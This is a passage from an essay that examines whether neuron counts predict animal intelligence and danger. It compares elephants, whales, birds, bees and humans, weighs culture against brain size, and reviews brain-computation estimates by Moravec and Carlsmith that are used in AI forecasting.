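| Grey parrot | 9 g | 1.6 billion | 0.9 billion |

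Some of these figures come from very few animals: one elephant, one whale, one macaw and two grey parrots. Olkowicz and colleagues didn't test behaviour. Their counts make it less surprising that a bird with a tiny brain can be clever, but they don't show that the number of neurons is the reason.

Before anyone had good neuron counts, biologists tried to improve on brain mass by correcting for the size of the body. The best-known correction is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its size. A common version, with both masses in grams, is

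EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A person who weighs 65 kg and has a 1,350 g brain has an encephalization quotient (EQ) of about 7, the highest of any species. If that person's weight doubled, their EQ would fall to 4.4, even though they would have the same number of neurons.

EQ also ranks some species oddly. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, cite an EQ of 1.3 for the African elephant, similar to a squirrel's or a camel's, although elephants cooperate and can recognise themselves in mirrors. Estimates vary, and *Aging*, a review of what elephants can teach us about growing old, gives living elephants an EQ of about 2.0.

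### The elephant

The total number of neurons alone does not determine how intelligent an animal is. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person but is not more intelligent.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues examined half the brain of an adult male African elephant and found that 97.5% of its neurons were in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but had about a third as many neurons. In most mammals the cerebellum has about four neurons for each neuron in the cortex, but in this elephant it had 45. The researchers speculate that the extra neurons process touch and movement in the trunk, which has no bones and can bend in almost any direction.

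They conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex is the simplest explanation for the superior abilities of humans. This number also ranks elephants plausibly, since their 5.6 billion cortical neurons put them below the great apes, which have an estimated 8 to 9 billion, and above baboons and macaques, which have 1 to 3 billion. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* is consistent with this ranking, describing elephants as less able than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors. Data from one elephant are enough to rule out the total number of neurons as a measure of intelligence, because individual variation could hardly hide a threefold difference, but they don't establish that the cortical number is the right replacement.

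### Pilot whales and orcas

Whales are a harder case because some studies estimate that they have more cortical neurons than humans. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used stereology to estimate the number of neurons in the neocortex (the main part of the cortex) of ten long-finned pilot whales. The average was 37.2 billion, almost twice the human figure from the same method. The paper concluded that the number of cortical neurons does not explain why humans are more intelligent than whales. Slice-based estimates for orcas are even higher, at about 43 billion.

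Herculano-Houzel's group thinks these figures are far too high. Whales are close relatives of hoofed mammals, and the group had predicted from its counts of hoofed mammals that a pilot whale would have only about 3 billion cortical neurons. An earlier study using stereology had found 12.8 billion cortical neurons in minke whales, but Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used a different method and found 3.2 billion, close to what their rule for non-primates predicts. They estimate about 5 billion for orcas by extending the rule for hoofed mammals.

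They attribute the difference to undersampling. The earlier minke study used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per pilot whale, so each counted neuron represents about 190 million in the final estimate.

Counting few cells makes an estimate less precise, but not necessarily too high. If the 198 cells are a fair sample, chance will typically move the result by about 7%, and Mortensen and colleagues put their error at 8%. It isn't clear that sampling unusually dense parts of the cortex would explain the high estimate either. For a minke whale to have 12.8 billion neurons, its grey matter would need an average of about 11,300 per milligram, but the densest block that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues measured had 4,510. The slice counts could still be too high if most of the samples came from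 the densest layers of the cortex. Otherwise, one of the two methods probably makes a systematic error with whale brains.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues defend their method by pointing out that both methods find similar numbers of non-neuronal cells in the minke cortex. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they counted about 133 billion non-neuronal cells. If their antibody had failed to mark 10 billion neurons, correcting the mistake would lower that number by only 7%. The better argument for the low count is that it fits the pattern in hoofed mammals. But some whales could still differ from that pattern, and the minke is a baleen whale, while pilot whales and orcas are toothed whales.

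Some evidence suggests that they do differ. Published lists of neuron counts now also give about 11.9 billion cortical neurons for the short-finned pilot whale, counted with the isotropic fractionator. This is several times the original prediction for pilot whales but below the human average. It is not yet clear whether humans have the most cortical neurons of any animal.

If the high estimates of whale neuron counts are right, people who think neuron counts predict intelligence will have to explain why whales don't seem more intelligent than humans. One possibility is that whales' neurons communicate slowly. *Neurons And Intelligence*, a 2019 Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, quotes a review by the researchers Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, who say that intelligence also depends on how tightly packed neurons are and how fast signals travel between them. Whales and elephants have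 loosely packed neurons and nerve fibres that carry signals slowly.

Another explanation is that whales evolved large brains to keep warm. Seawater draws heat from the body much faster than air does. Over half the glia (supporting cells) in the white matter under a minke whale's cortex contain proteins thought to produce heat. This could explain a heavy brain full of glia, but not why a whale would need 37 billion neurons.

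Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the pilot whale's main hearing area has 2.3 billion neurons, only 6% of the whale's total, so basic hearing doesn't account for the excess. Some people suggest that echolocation, finding objects by their echoes, takes up much of the whale brain, and other areas may also process echoes. Whales may also be more intelligent than we realise. It is difficult to give them the tests used on apes because they have no hands and live in the open sea.

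### What happens when researchers test animals

Most of the large comparisons used brain size because neuron counts were available for few species. These comparisons differ on whether to correct brain size for body size.

*Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates* (2007), by Robert Deaner and colleagues, compared several brain measures with an overall cognitive score for each kind of primate. The scores came from an earlier analysis that combined the results of many laboratory experiments. Absolute brain size predicted the scores best, while encephalization quotient (EQ) and other measures that correct for body size did poorly. Neocortex size was no better a predictor than whole-brain size. Because bigger primate brains reliably have more neurons, these results are what you would expect if neuron number matters, but comparing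 primates can't show whether it matters more than brain size.

In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, including birds, rodents, apes and elephants. In one test, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then switched to a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the opening instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. In the other test, an animal repeatedly found food in one container, then watched someone move the food to another container and had to search there instead. Across species, absolute brain volume predicted success better than brain volume corrected for body size. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species living in larger groups did not.

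Studying birds helps separate the effects of neuron number and brain size. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave ravens the cylinder test, and the ravens made no mistakes. They did as well as great apes with brains more than 20 times as heavy, which is evidence against brain volume as a predictor of performance. The result doesn't clearly support neuron number either, because a raven's pallium has about 1.2 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's cortex has six or seven times as many. When several species get nearly everything right, a test can't show which of them is most capable. The cylinder test also measures only one kind of self-control, and animals that have already encountered glass or clear plastic may have an advantage.

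Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues got a different result in *Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores* (2016). They put food in latched metal boxes, scaled to each animal's size, and gave them to 140 zoo animals from 39 carnivore species. About a third of the animals opened the latch. Species with larger brains for their body size did better, so in this study correcting for body size helped predict success.

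Bears were the most successful family, opening the box about 70% of the time, which doesn't fit the neuron theory well. Herculano-Houzel's group found only about 250 million cortical neurons in a brown bear, a quarter of what they expected for its cortex and about the same as in a house cat. Again, they had only one animal, and they suspect that bears lose neurons because they get too little energy, which also drives them to hibernate. Bears are also strong, have useful claws and spend much of their lives getting at hidden food, so their success at opening a latched box may depend on these traits as well as intelligence.

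AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tried to compare birds and monkeys directly in *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). The researchers selected two pairs of animals with similar total neuron counts: squirrel monkeys and macaws, which have just over 3 billion neurons, and owl monkeys and grey parrots, which have about half as many. They collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild, removed clues to the animals' identity where possible, and asked people to rate how intelligent the behaviour seemed.

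The project reports 83 participants. For the main survey, it recruited 104 paid online workers and analysed answers from the 77 who understood the instructions. Those 77 rated the two animals with more neurons as more intelligent overall, and didn't consistently favour either monkeys or birds. AI Impacts takes this as weak evidence that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities.

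"Weak" is accurate because nearly all of the difference came from tool use. The squirrel monkeys and macaws scored over 3.5 points higher than the other two animals on that question, while no two animals differed by more than 1.5 points on any other. The owl monkeys scored higher than the macaws on finding their way and choosing shelter, even though macaws have twice as many neurons. The animals compared on care of young all scored about the same.

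AI Impacts found no reports of owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools in the wild and treated this as evidence that they don't. But grey parrots can use tools in captivity. Both species are wary of new objects, and researchers have watched them in the wild much less than they have watched squirrel monkeys. The survey participants weren't experts on animals, and nobody has checked whether this kind of survey gives the right answer for animals whose abilities we already know. The result is therefore only weak evidence that neuron counts predict animal abilities.

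### Choosing the brain region afterwards

AI Impacts matched its animals by total number of neurons, a measure that the elephant had already discredited. Mammals have most of their neurons in the cerebellum, while birds have most of theirs in the pallium, so animals with similar totals can have very different numbers in the region that matters on the cortical theory. According to the table above, a grey parrot has about twice as many neurons in that region as an owl monkey, and a macaw has about 40% more than a squirrel monkey. If the cortical theory were right, the birds should have done better than the monkeys in both comparisons. They didn't, or at least not clearly, so the survey fits the total count slightly better than the cortical one.

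The survey is probably too crude to matter, as supporters of the cortical theory could point out. But they may be tempted to raise this objection only when they dislike the result. If people can choose whether to count neurons in the whole brain, the cortex or some smaller region after seeing how clever an animal is, they can make almost any result fit.

Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best measure of cognitive ability. By that measure, an elephant has 256 billion neurons and a human has about 85 billion. After the elephant's neurons were counted, she and her colleagues settled on the number in the cortex alone.

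Researchers had a reasonable excuse for not choosing sooner between counting neurons in the whole brain and counting only those in the cortex. In most mammals the cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cortex, so both counts rank the species in nearly the same order. Only unusual animals such as elephants and brown bears can show which count predicts ability better. Herculano-Houzel's theory has some support from anatomy, because she correctly predicted that the elephant's cortex would have fewer neurons than a human's. But the case for ignoring the cerebellum is still partly that including it gives the wrong answer, by ranking elephants above humans. In their elephant study, she and her colleagues note that the cerebellum works closely with the front of the cortex and contributes to thinking. They suggest that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons do something other than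 thinking, which may be right, but nobody has traced the connections that would show it.

If pilot whales do have more cortical neurons than humans, someone who thinks neuron counts predict ability could say that only the areas that combine information from different senses matter. That could be true, but it would only explain away the whale counts unless they named the areas before counting the neurons in them, and then predicted how animals would do on a test that nobody had given them yet.

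Our intuitions about animal intelligence are just as flexible. Most people have no firm intuition about whether a baboon is smarter than a minke whale, and might accept either order. This weakens Alexander's 2019 claim that a list of animals ranked by number of cortical neurons beautifully matches our intuitions about which are more intelligent.

### Bees and jumping spiders

A honeybee can learn an abstract rule with fewer than a million neurons, less than a ten-thousandth of the human total. Martin Giurfa and colleagues showed this in *The concepts of "sameness" and "difference" in an insect* (2001). A bee saw a colour at the entrance to a maze, then chose between two paths and got sugar if it took the one marked with the same colour. The bees could then apply the rule to black-and-white patterns they had not seen during training. Other bees learned to choose the mark that was different.

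Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, can choose a route before setting off. In experiments by Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson in the 1990s, a spider on a raised platform could see a dish of prey and two routes, only one of which led to the prey. To reach either route, the spider had to climb down and lose sight of the dish. The spiders chose the correct route more often than chance, even when they had to walk past the start of the wrong one.

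These results show that neither rule-learning nor planning requires billions of neurons, so a small brain alone doesn't rule out a particular ability. Size may still affect how many different things an animal can learn. A *Portia* spider is good at planning routes to prey, which its ancestors have needed to do for millions of years, but there is no evidence that it could learn to open a latch or follow another animal's gaze. Bees differ from monkeys in almost everything besides neuron count, so the fairest test would compare bees with closely related insects that live in a similar way but have more or fewer neurons.

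### Why should more neurons help at all?

In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, Alexander asks how having 150 billion neurons instead of 100 billion could help with a typical IQ question, in which you see a few shapes and pick the one that comes next. It seems natural that a larger brain should be able to store more facts, but you need hardly any facts to answer such a question.

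His first idea is that a larger brain stores more patterns and solves a new puzzle by finding the most similar old one. He rejects this because practice has too little effect. A gifted beginner may do better than someone who has done thousands of these puzzles and so has more of them in memory.

Alexander favors the explanation that brains have more concepts to represent than neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several. Researchers who study artificial networks call this superposition. For example, if the same neuron responds to both "rotated" and "striped", activity caused by stripes can look like evidence of a rotation. A larger network can give each concept more neurons of its own, which reduces these mix-ups. Alexander suggests that fewer mix-ups let a person explore more possible solutions before losing track of the problem.

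A friend he quotes gives a more mathematical answer. A network has to approximate some function, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and having more adjustable pieces helps it approximate complicated functions. Suppose we approximate the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 with n straight lines that join points on the curve at equally spaced values of x. The largest error is 1/(4n²), so one line is off by up to 0.25, two lines by up to 0.0625 and ten by up to 0.0025. Adding lines always reduces the error, but by less each time. If the curve had been a straight line, one piece would have been enough. A bee may manage with so few neurons because the rules it needs are simple.

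The friend adds that spare neurons can make learning easier. A network that is only just large enough to solve a problem may have only one arrangement that works. With spare neurons, it can solve the same problem in many ways, so learning is more likely to find one. Learning to solve another problem is also less likely to damage the solution it already has.

Alexander offers these explanations of how more neurons could help as speculation. As far as he knows, nobody has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons, although people with larger brains do score slightly higher on average. The explanations also depend on what the extra neurons connect to and what they learn. An elephant, for example, has 250 billion neurons in its cerebellum, and if Herculano-Houzel and colleagues are right, these make it very good at using its trunk.

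## Which animals do harm, and how much of it intelligence explains

Mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal does, and humans come second. Elephants and whales have far more neurons than mosquitoes but are not among the biggest killers of people. Humans are therefore a very good example of a link between brains and danger, but most other animals don't fit the pattern.

### Deaths and neuron counts

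The death figures in this table are 2023 estimates from Our World in Data's *What are the world’s deadliest animals* (2026). The smaller figures appear in its chart, which Superfactful's *Mosquitos and Snakes Kill Hundreds of Thousands of People Annually* reproduces. The figure for humans covers people killed by other people in wars and crimes. The neuron counts are for the whole brain because a mosquito has no cortex.

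| | Neurons in the brain | People killed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes | 220,000 | 760,000 |
| Venomous snakes | 5 to 11 million | 100,000 |
| Crocodiles | 83 million | over 150 |
| Dogs | 2.3 billion | 40,000 |
| Big cats (lion) | 4.7 billion | 300 |
| Bears (brown bear) | 9.6 billion | 20 |
| Hippopotamuses | about 11 billion (guess) | over 50 |
| Humans | 86 billion | 600,000 |
| Orcas | over 130 billion (guess) | none |
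| Elephants (African) | 257 billion | 1,000 |

The mosquito count comes from *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021), which found similar results for three species. The crocodile count comes from *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022), which reports that a 90 kg Nile crocodile has half as many neurons as a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird. The hippo and orca counts are guesses based on relatives. A giraffe, whose brain is about as big as a hippo's, has 10.8 billion neurons, and a short-finned pilot whale has 128 billion. No wild orca is confirmed to have killed a person, though captive orcas have killed four.

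A rank correlation shows whether the two columns put the animals in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of animals and d is the difference between an animal's two ranks. Mosquitoes have the fewest neurons and cause the most deaths, so their d is 9. For all ten animals the squared differences add up to 240, which gives a correlation of −0.45. Without humans they add up to 200 and the correlation is −0.67. In this table, animals with more neurons tend to kill fewer people, and including humans weakens the tendency.

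Ten animals are too few to support much of a conclusion. If there were no relation, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.45, positive or negative, about one time in five. Even the −0.67 is on the edge of what statisticians usually accept. The choice of animals matters more than the small number, since most of them are in the table because they kill people. Adding five harmless animals with small brains (a fruit fly, a house gecko, a guppy, a hamster and a goldcrest) changes the correlation from −0.45 to about +0.17.

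The death figures are also uncertain. An undated list in Time gives 1,000 deaths a year from crocodiles and 300 from elephants, which reverses their order in the table. Its figure for humans is 1.6 million because it includes accidents. Using those three figures changes the correlation to about −0.5. The table still shows that neuron count alone doesn't determine how many people a species kills. Mosquitoes, with 220,000 neurons, kill hundreds of times as many people as elephants, with 257 billion, and no plausible error in the data could account for that difference.

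### Disease, venom and contact with people

Mosquitoes kill by spreading disease. Malaria causes over 80% of these deaths, and WHO estimates that it killed 610,000 people in 2024. *Plasmodium*, the parasite that causes malaria, has a single cell and no neurons. Most people killed by dogs die of rabies, which is caused by a virus, and viruses are not even cells. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis kills over a million people a year and needs no animal to carry it.

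Pathogens can even overcome human defences without any intelligence. Malaria parasites have become resistant to one drug after another because, when a drug kills most of a huge population, the few parasites with a helpful mutation survive and multiply. Selection among billions of random variations can produce a solution that looks clever, and neuron counts do not measure this kind of danger.

If we remove the animals that kill mainly by disease or venom (mosquitoes, dogs and snakes), the negative correlation nearly disappears. It becomes +0.11 with humans included and −0.03 without them. Infection and venom are very effective ways to kill people, and neither needs a large brain, so the table doesn't show that intelligence makes animals safer.

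Death totals also depend heavily on how many animals there are and how often they meet people. There are only about 450,000 elephants, so they kill about one person a year for every 450 elephants, compared with one for every 13,500 humans. By this measure, an average elephant is about 30 times as deadly to people as an average person. Hippos have a low total because people seldom meet them, but Our World in Data reports that, of the typical safari animals, they are the most likely to kill you in a given encounter.

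The inland taipan, an Australian snake, has enough venom in one bite to kill over 100 people, according to Superfactful, but has no recorded human victims because it is shy and lives in remote places. Australia has many venomous snakes, and good antivenom. *Australia's deadliest animal revealed*, from Macquarie University, puts the country's animal-related deaths at only about 32 a year, 71% of which involve land mammals. Many of those deaths are accidents with horses, which don't intend to hurt anyone.

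### A bear's strength and a cat's cortex

*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that a brown bear has only about as many cortical neurons as a house cat, though the bear studied weighed 350 kg and the cat 4.5 kg. A bear is much more dangerous to people than a cat, so the number of cortical neurons doesn't explain the difference.

The bear has eight times as many neurons in total as the cat, but nearly all the extra ones are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, so they may be part of what it takes to run a large body. A golden retriever in the study also had more cortical neurons than the lion (627 million versus 545 million), though lions are more dangerous. The study had only one bear and one lion, so the exact order could change, but the bear's count would have to be too low by an implausible amount for its brain to explain why it is so much more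 dangerous than a cat.

Hunters don't seem to need more neurons than the animals they hunt either. The researchers had expected that outwitting prey might favour more cortical neurons, but found that carnivores have about as many as hoofed mammals with a cortex of the same weight. A greater kudu, an antelope that lions eat, has about 760 million, more than the lion.

How often an animal's attacks kill people probably depends on its motive as well as its strength. Air & Space Magazine's *What 70 Years of Data Says About Where Predators Kill Humans* describes a study of 5,440 attacks on people by large carnivores. The victim died in 65% of attacks by big cats, 49% of attacks by wolves and other canids, and 9% of attacks by bears. Many bears are heavier than any wolf and could easily kill a person. A likely reason they kill less often is that they often attack to drive someone away from their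 cubs or food, while a tiger or lion may be trying to eat the person. Body weight and neuron count don't measure this difference in propensity.

### Harm to other species

Counting only human deaths leaves out most of the harm animals do. *The impact of free-ranging domestic cats on wildlife of the United States* (Scott Loss and colleagues, 2013) estimates that cats kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in that country. Bears kill far fewer. There are far more cats than bears, and cats can stay numerous even where prey is scarce because people feed many of them.

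Humans look much more exceptional by this measure than they do in the table. For *The unique ecology of human predators* (2015), Chris Darimont and colleagues collected 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that a predator kills each year. They found that humans catch adult fish at up to 14 times the typical rate of other marine predators. Human hunters also kill large carnivores at about nine times the rate at which carnivores kill one another, but they kill plant-eating land mammals at about the same rate as other predators.

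The study compares only adult prey, and many wild predators concentrate on the young, so it exaggerates the difference in total killing. Darimont and colleagues have a good reason to focus on adults, because killing those that breed does more damage to a population. Their results also suggest that intelligence isn't the main reason for the high rates, since the people who hunt deer have the same kind of brain as the people who catch tuna. Fishing fleets have engines, huge nets and a world market, so they can keep fishing long after a predator that depended on a single kind of fish would have starved.

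Humans may have wiped out large animals long before they had any of this equipment. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, Australia and South America lost over 80% of their genera (groups of related species) of mammals heavier than 44 kg, and North America lost about 70%. Eurasia lost about a third and Africa less than a fifth. The losses were worst where people arrived late and the animals had no experience of human hunters. Earlier ice ages had ended without comparable losses. In New Zealand, the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of people arriving around 1300, without any large change in climate.

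Hunters wouldn't have needed to kill a large share of the animals each year to do this. Suppose a population of slow-breeding animals can grow by 5% a year, and people start killing 7% of it each year. The population then shrinks by about 2.4% a year and halves every 29 years. After 500 years, a population of 10 million falls to fewer than 100. This can happen without anyone intending it or even noticing it.

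Some researchers think a changing climate caused many of the extinctions. In North America, many of the losses came during abrupt warming and cooling near the end of the last ice age, and archaeologists have found few sites where people clearly killed any of the lost species besides mammoths and mastodons. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines in North America* (2021), by Mathew Stewart and colleagues, used the number of dated remains to track human and animal populations and found that the animals' declines correlated with temperature changes but not with human numbers. By contrast, Christopher Sandom and colleagues (2014) compared losses around the world and found that they followed the history of human settlement, with at most a weak link to climate in Eurasia.

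Evidence from islands strongly indicates that humans can cause such extinctions. On the continents, both causes probably contributed, and the balance differed from place to place. This evidence supports the claim that humans are unusually dangerous, but it can't show whether their brain size is the reason.

Introduced birds provide a better test of brain size because there are many species to compare. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005), Daniel Sol and colleagues examined over 600 cases in which people had released birds outside their native range. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. These species also tended to invent more new ways of feeding, which could explain how their larger brains helped.

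This is some of the best evidence that brains give animals power in unfamiliar places. But the study used brain size corrected for body size, not the number of neurons. It also measured whether the birds survived, and a bird can settle in a new country without doing much harm. Some of the most destructive invaders have few neurons or none. The brown tree snake wiped out most of the native forest birds on Guam. A fungus that infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians has probably caused about 90 extinctions, more than researchers attribute to any other disease.

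### What made humans exceptional

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans depend mainly on cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people copy from others, improve and pass on. After many generations, a group can have tools and methods that none of its members could have invented alone. Henrich thinks the simplest explanation for human power, that people have large brains and can work out how to do things other animals can't, gives individual intelligence too much credit.

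He supports this with stories of explorers stranded in places where other people lived comfortably. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian desert. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern whose spores contain an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and knew how to prepare it safely. Burke and Wills had human brains too, but they lacked this knowledge and apparently skipped important steps. They ate plenty of nardoo, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

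These stories show that intelligence is a poor substitute for local knowledge, though the explorers were also exhausted and had little time to experiment. *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, offers a more controlled comparison. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests involved physical tasks, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing the right tool. Others involved learning from people or understanding what people were trying to do.

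The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and both kinds of ape got about a third. In one social test, an adult showed them how to get a reward out of a tube. Many of the children copied the method, while the apes mostly tried their own and failed.

A child of that age has a brain nearly three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, with roughly twice as many cortical neurons. If these gave a general advantage in reasoning, the children should have done better on the physical tests. Critics object that the social tests favoured the children, who were dealing with a member of their own species and had a parent nearby. That could explain part of the social gap, but it makes the apes' equal performance on the physical tests more impressive. A more serious limitation is that the children were very young. Adult humans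 would easily beat adult chimpanzees on harder physical problems, and the study doesn't show how much of that advantage comes from later brain development rather than years of teaching.

If people get most of their abilities from one another, the size of the group matters as well as the size of the brain. Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) has a simple model of this. Everyone in a group of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most of the copies are worse than the original, but a few people get lucky or have a good idea and do better. From one generation to the next, the average skill changes by

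−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. If α is 7 and β is 1, a group of 100 loses about 1.8 units of skill per generation, while a group of 10,000 gains about 2.8. With these values, a group needs about 616 people to break even. The larger group does better because it has more chances to produce someone who improves on the best existing method, even though its members are no cleverer.

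Henrich uses this to explain why the people of Tasmania, cut off from mainland Australia by rising seas, stopped making bone tools and had much simpler equipment than people on the mainland. His critics reply that the Tasmanians may have had less use for these things. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that the archaeological evidence doesn't support the model, and that its assumption that everyone copies the best person is unrealistic. The exact formula is doubtful, but it is much harder to dispute that a lone inventor has fewer ideas to build on than someone connected to millions of people.

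Human history over the last 10,000 years is strong evidence for the importance of culture. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons while their brains stayed about the same size or perhaps shrank a little, so brain size can't explain their increase in power. Over the same period, the population grew from perhaps 5 million to over 8 billion, and people developed farming, writing, states and long-distance trade.

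Coordination also lets people use knowledge that no individual has. The American project that built the first atomic bombs employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Animals with tiny brains can sometimes coordinate too. An ant has about 250,000 neurons, but Argentine ants form colonies that cooperate over huge areas and drive out native ants. This is one reason the size of a single AI model may be a poor guide to what a large group of AI agents could do together.

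### Was a larger brain needed for culture?

People who emphasise brain size can reasonably reply that a large brain could be necessary for cumulative culture, even if enlarging it further adds little. Copying a complicated method requires memory, attention and some understanding of what the other person is trying to do, and language makes all of this easier. Chimpanzees in different places have different traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but these rarely build up into anything more complex. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and perhaps culture could accumulate only once they had passed a certain size.

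Such a threshold would fit most of the evidence. The difference in neuron count between a lion and an elephant would have little effect on their power, because both are below the threshold. Human power could have grown over the last 10,000 years without larger brains, because everyone was already above it. Bostrom's comparison between humans and gorillas would then be partly right. Gorillas couldn't catch up with us through larger groups or more time, because their brains lack something they would need first.

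Still, there are reasons to doubt that brain size made the difference. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and died out, possibly in part because they lived in small, scattered groups. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Alice Bridges and colleagues trained bees to open a two-step puzzle box, at first by giving them an extra reward for the first step. Some untrained bees then learned both steps from these demonstrators, although no bee had worked them out alone. Bees don't improve the technique over generations, but an animal evidently doesn't need billions of neurons to learn from others something it couldn't invent itself.

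Larger brains and culture may also have promoted each other. Henrich argues that culture favoured larger brains because individuals who could store more of their group's knowledge were more likely to survive, and that cooking and better tools supplied the energy those brains needed.

The biggest difficulty is that only one living species has built up culture on this scale. Humans differ from other apes in brain size, but also in language, length of childhood, ability to cooperate with strangers and having their hands free while walking. Orcas may have more cortical neurons than we do, hunt in coordinated groups and pass on hunting methods to their young, but they have no hands and can't light fires underwater. With only one case, we can't tell whether our ancestors crossed a threshold in neuron count or happened to have a large brain along with several other traits that mattered as much.

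## Forecasts that use the human brain as a yardstick

If human abilities depend mainly on how much computing a brain does, forecasters should be able to predict when machines will have them. They estimate how many operations the brain performs per second, extend the trend in computer power until machines can do as many, and expect machines to be as capable as people at about that date. People who worry about AI often treat the same date as the start of the danger. Forecasters who use this method have predicted the growth of computer power fairly well but have had much more trouble predicting what computers would be able to do with it.

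### Moravec and the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so doing the retina's job should take 100 × 1 million × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

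Moravec tried to check his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two about equal. This is a weak test, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a different fraction would have fitted a different estimate just as well.

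Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030. He thought AI had disappointed people for so long because the computers that AI researchers used from 1960 to 1990 stayed at about a million instructions per second, which he compared to the power of an insect's brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also compared brains with hardware and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

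### How much computing does a brain do?

The most careful attempt to answer this question came from Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several kinds of estimate:

| Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Add up the signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
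| Scale up from Moravec's retina estimate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scale up from neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scale up from networks that recognise images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Compare communication in brains and computers | from under 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Apply the physical limit on a 20-watt computer | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on counting the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each one, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thinks the same total would probably also cover the processes that determine whether each neuron fires, as well as learning, though he is less sure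 about learning.

The other methods depend on bolder guesses. To scale up from an image-recognition network, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex does the same job as the network and how much worse the network performs than a person. He calls these numbers "very made-up". The physical-limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. An ideal computer using the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations per second, but the brain may compute in a very different way, so this isn't a strict upper limit.

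Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. The estimate comes to roughly 10²¹ if every neuron needs a network as large as the one Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate a rat neuron. Spieler and colleagues' network was much smaller, so 10²¹ is probably much too high.

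Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to match the brain, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are sufficient, but a better design might need far fewer. So even a perfect estimate of the brain's computation wouldn't show that a less powerful machine is safe.

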